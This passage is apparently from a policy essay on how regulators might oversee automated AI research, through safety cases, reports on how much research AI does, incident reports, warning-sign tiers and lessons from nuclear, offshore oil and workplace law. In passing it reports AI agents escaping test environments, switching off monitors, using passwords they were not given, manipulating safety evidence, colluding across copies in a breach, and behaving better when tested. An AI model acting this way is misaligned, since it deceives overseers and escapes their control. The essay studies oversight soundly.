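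Automated research makes the argument harder to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that a developer at this stage show that neither outsiders nor its own staff, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. It also recommends that developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence, since by then those systems might have done much of the analysis behind the argument. The August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which may catch some mistakes but can hardly be called independent.

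Nobody knows what a long chain of self-improving systems would do. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. A developer could more plausibly make a case for the next model alone, covering what it can access and who checks its work, and then make a new case for its successor. But if a company produced a new generation every four weeks, the regulator would have to review 13 cases a year from that company, each written by people who knew the system far better than the reviewers did.

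### Anthropic's move away from fixed levels

Anthropic has moved from fixed rules towards arguments. In 2024 it gave up tests chosen in advance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer lists the safeguards that future models would need, because the company had found such lists "overly rigid". Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about each danger, ideally judged by third parties.

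Anthropic said its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also found that governments were acting slowly and that one company could not provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

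The ambiguity gives regulators, too, a good reason to avoid fixed levels. The difficulty of acting alone is a better argument for binding every company than for loosening the rules. Williams and Freund, researchers at the policy institute GovAI, similarly argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to Anthropic's rewritten policy, mainly because it dropped the company's implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could be very costly. Williams and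 Freund welcomed the new risk reports, which cover some internal models, but noted that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework".

Critics can fairly object that the rewrite removed the policy's binding threshold. Under the old policy, an outsider could at least ask whether a model had reached a capability level and whether the matching safeguards were in place. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to make good arguments about risk. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is.

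Events in November 2026 showed that Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research now does little to bind the company. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Even after the filing, the policy required Anthropic to stop only in the few situations where it had promised to delay. The company could also argue that an outside review was not yet compulsory because its finding concerned future models.

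In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a halt to the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A company can evidently act without a binding line, but it can also resume when it likes, and a halt to general release does not by itself slow research inside the company.

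The objection is weaker against a law. If a developer may not proceed until a regulator has accepted its safety case, that acceptance is the binding requirement, and anyone can check whether the regulator has given it. People would still argue about what counts as safe, but the developer would have to wait while they did.

### Reporting how much of the research AI does

On 28 September 2026, twenty-two researchers proposed a more modest duty, along with some much stronger powers. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity for a programme at the University of Cambridge (Stan 2026, *The window for action may close*). They warned that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less.

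According to the summary in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. Auditors would work inside the companies. 정 (2026) adds in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that there would be a way to scale back or pause work at a company that failed to meet safety standards.

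The researchers do not think such an explosion is certain. According to Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, they acknowledge obstacles including limited computing power and slow training runs. But the reports would be useful whether or not progress accelerates. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* is more cautious but also supports better data. It argues that new evidence probably would not settle whether progress will speed up or level off, because each side makes different assumptions about how AI research works. Still, the paper describes the existing evidence as insufficient and better access as valuable.

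The regulator would need common definitions and people able to audit the figures. Nobody can currently compare Anthropic's 26% of work led by Claude with OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A law could require both companies to report the same few measures every quarter. They would probably report fairly honestly as long as little depended on the figures. If a company needed a licence once AI led 50% of its work, it could have its staff approve a few more steps and report 45%. An inspector working in the building would be more likely to notice that the approvals were only a formality.

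The power to pause work is harder to design. The 22 researchers' suggestions include a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities, but nobody can yet measure that growth precisely enough to enforce one. They also suggest monitoring high-stakes experiments and being able to shut them down, which seems more practical because an inspector would only have to judge one experiment, such as a training run in which agents could alter their own monitoring.

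American law offers two models for such an order. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out immediately, while a federal workplace-safety inspector has to ask a court to stop the work. For AI, a reasonable compromise would be an order that takes effect immediately but lapses after a short time unless a court confirms it, since a dangerous experiment could do its damage before a court ruled.

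### Reporting incidents

California and New York require developers to report some incidents, but mostly after someone has been hurt. A wider duty would also cover near misses, such as an agent that leaves its test environment, switches off a monitor or uses a password it was not supposed to have. These reports would give the regulator evidence of what models tend to do as well as what they can do, without anyone having to predict which abilities will matter.

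The regulator would need a way to sort incident reports. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. At one hour each, 30,000 reports would occupy about 17 inspectors for a year. A sensible rule would require full reports on the worst cases and only a count of the rest.

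It would also have to avoid punishing companies for looking for faults. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. A similar protection for AI developers should cover reporting a fault but not failing to fix it. Regulators should also interpret trends in reports carefully, because a company may report twice as many faults only because it installed a better monitor.

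### Warning signs that start a review

Intelligence analysts use "indications and warning" to mean watching for signs, often chosen in advance, that an attack may be coming. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the term to AI. In regulation, a warning sign would require the regulator to look more closely without prohibiting anything.

The regulator can use weaker evidence for a review than for a ban, because a false alarm then takes up some of the developer's staff time instead of blocking a product. METR's main estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A ban triggered at 2 would lead to lengthy litigation over such an estimate, since the interval includes values on both sides of the threshold. A review triggered at 1.5 would have applied across the whole interval, although some of METR's other methods gave lower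 results.

A warning sign could also be a configuration, meaning how a developer has set up its AI systems and what those systems may do without approval. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, started a project on recursive self-improvement with an $875,000 grant because nobody had agreed which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. In the project's first essay, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (December 2026), Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

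Huxiu's Chinese commentary *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) had already worked out a full scheme of this kind, with five tiers. It objects that OpenAI and Anthropic regulate by capability and catastrophic risk and do not break up the self-improvement loop itself.

| What the AI system does | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Assists with ordinary research | Nothing extra |
| Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolate the system and keep logs |
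| Forms its own hypotheses and changes a model's structure | Limit its access to resources and accept outside testing |
| Carries out most of the research process | Obtain a special licence and accept continuous auditing |
| Improves itself in a complete loop | Never run it unsupervised, and obtain an international evaluation of every experiment |

Anthropic would probably be in the third tier, since Claude leads about a quarter of its research, and it could soon reach the fourth. The scheme would also stop any one system from doing all three of the following steps: proposing a change, making it and judging the result. This is the best part of the proposal, because an inspector can check who does each step without measuring the speed of research.

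Companies could still comply only on paper. A person who approves 500 changes in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each, yet the permissions would show a human in the loop. Inspectors would have to check how often reviewers reject changes and how long they spend on each one. They would also need to know what a review should examine. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* proposes that the US government's testing centre write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in capability, and those guidelines could cover this.

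### A list that the regulator can extend

Legislators who prefer a list could let the regulator add to it under fixed criteria. US drug law works this way. The Attorney General can temporarily ban a new drug to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", after considering how people are abusing it and the risk to public health. The ban lasts up to two years, and can be extended for a third, while officials decide whether to make it permanent. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

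An AI law could similarly let the regulator add a hazard to its list for two years if the hazard could cause mass casualties, there was evidence of it in real systems, and a usable test for it existed. Under such a law, the regulator might have added attacks by a developer's own agents within weeks of the Hugging Face breach. Congress took no such action in the months that followed.

The legislature would want a way to overrule additions. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission add to its list of high-risk uses, and either the Parliament or the Council can block an addition within three months. Congress can't copy this exactly, because *INS v. Chadha* (1983) requires both chambers to pass a measure and send it to the President. A President who supported the regulator could veto the measure, and Congress would normally need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override the veto. A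 sunset, under which an entry expires unless Congress votes to keep it, is therefore the stronger check in the United States.

This approach avoids the slowness of a closed list but doesn't solve the measurement problem. The regulator could add "dangerous automated AI research" in a week and still have no reliable way to tell when a company had reached it. The table compares all five approaches against the tests for a listed hazard.

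| Approach | Clear definition | Visible before harm | Attributable | Hard to game | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | No, "acceptably safe" needs judgement | Yes | Yes | Only with expert reviewers | Wait for acceptance |
| Reports on automation | Yes, once the law sets the units | Yes | Yes | While little depends on them | Report |
| Incident reports | Mostly | For near misses | Yes, inside the company | Not if developers stop looking | Report and fix the fault |
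| Warning signs | Yes for permissions, less so for speed | Yes | Yes | Partly | Undergo a review |
| Extendable list | Depends on the entry | Depends on the entry | Depends on the entry | Depends on the entry | Set by the law |

The duties that are easiest to define give the regulator the least power. A legislature could address this by linking the duties, so that a warning sign in the reports triggers a review, and a worrying review leads the regulator to demand a safety case. Most developers would then never have to write a safety case.

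### Broad standards in other industries

Regulators in other industries have worked for decades with standards as vague as "acceptably safe". The US Atomic Energy Act requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety, and doesn't define the phrase. In 1968 a federal appeals court called the law virtually unique in how much it left to the regulator, but still upheld the regulator's decision that a Florida reactor didn't have to be able to withstand an enemy attack. The standard's breadth was useful in 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for a prolonged loss of power on the ground that adequate protection required it.

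This discretion is easier to accept because the Commission uses a numerical benchmark for risk of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. For about 94 reactors, that would be roughly one accident a century. Engineers estimate each plant's risk partly from long records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. The Commission also stations inspectors at the plants, and companies and members of the public can challenge its decisions in court.

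American workplace law has a similar catch-all, the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce it, officials must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible precaution existed. They used the clause against SeaWorld after a killer whale drowned a trainer in 2010, although no specific rule covered killer whales. An appeals court upheld the citation in 2014, partly because SeaWorld's precautions showed that it knew of the danger.

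A clause like this might suit loss of control well. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely to go beyond what users intended, so after the breach the company would have struggled to argue that it had not recognised the hazard. However, developers might respond to such a clause by publishing less.

Britain's offshore oil industry is the closest precedent for safety cases. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government required operators to submit a safety case and barred them from operating until the regulator had accepted it. Operators must reduce risks until any further precaution would cost grossly more than it was worth. They also report oil and gas leaks, so the regulator can see where safety is getting worse before there is an explosion.

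Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. An official inquiry called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who wrote it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe, and the firm hired to check their work independently had failed to stop them. An AI developer whose models have not yet caused a disaster could easily make the same mistake.

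Only part of what makes these systems work exists for AI. The nearest thing to a measured failure rate is probably from OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra seriously misbehaved about once in 1,600. But that rate describes one model in ordinary work, and its successor may behave differently. Engineers can often assume that pumps at different plants fail independently, whereas 1,200 copies of one model may share a flaw and help each other exploit it, as happened at Hugging Face. Unlike a pump, a model may also recognise a test and behave better because of it.

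Inspection would be easier to provide. METR and AISI have shown that outsiders can examine developers' systems, and a law could replace the invitations they depend on with a right of access. Courts also already exist, but if a judge took six months to decide a case, the company might have replaced the model several times by then.

A regulator backed by inspection and courts but without reliable failure rates could reasonably use a broad standard to demand information, monitoring or better security. Halting a company's research on the same basis would be much harder to justify, because neither the regulator nor the company could show how likely a catastrophe was.

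### Vagueness, capture and mission creep

A developer facing a broad standard cannot know in advance what will satisfy it. Other industries reduce this problem by building up guidance and decided cases. But much of the evidence in AI is commercially secret, and a company learns little from a rival's accepted safety case if the important parts are redacted. METR's review of Anthropic's August report used a partial remedy. Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. A regulator could publish its decisions on the same terms. Smaller developers would still be at a disadvantage, since they could not afford as many experts to work out what the regulator would accept.

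The danger of capture is that reviewers come to see things the way the companies do. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors and notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's November report. "Commissioned" may mislead, because METR was unpaid, but it did need Anthropic's permission for access. A similar concern applies to the 22 researchers, some of whom work for companies that their proposals would regulate.

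Some written protections against capture already exist. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, and since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the company's choice of reviewer. A law could instead let the regulator choose the reviewer. It could also rotate inspectors, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does by limiting how long they stay at one plant. A closed list would give a captured official less to decide, but it would not prevent capture, because somebody would still have to design and grade the weapons tests.

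Mission creep may be the hardest objection. A regulator that could see everything inside an AI company might be tempted to act on job losses, political bias or market power. The 22 researchers themselves want governments to prepare for disruption to labour markets and for threats to checks and balances. These are serious subjects, but elected politicians should decide how to handle them.

Legislators could let the regulator collect information on a wide range of effects but issue orders only to prevent harm above a fixed size, such as the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in California's law. The regulator would still have ample power to deal with agents that break out of tests. It would find it difficult to order a company to slow down its research, because it would have to show how faster research was likely to cause harm on that scale. A legislature that wants its regulator to be able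 to order such slowdowns should say so in the statute.
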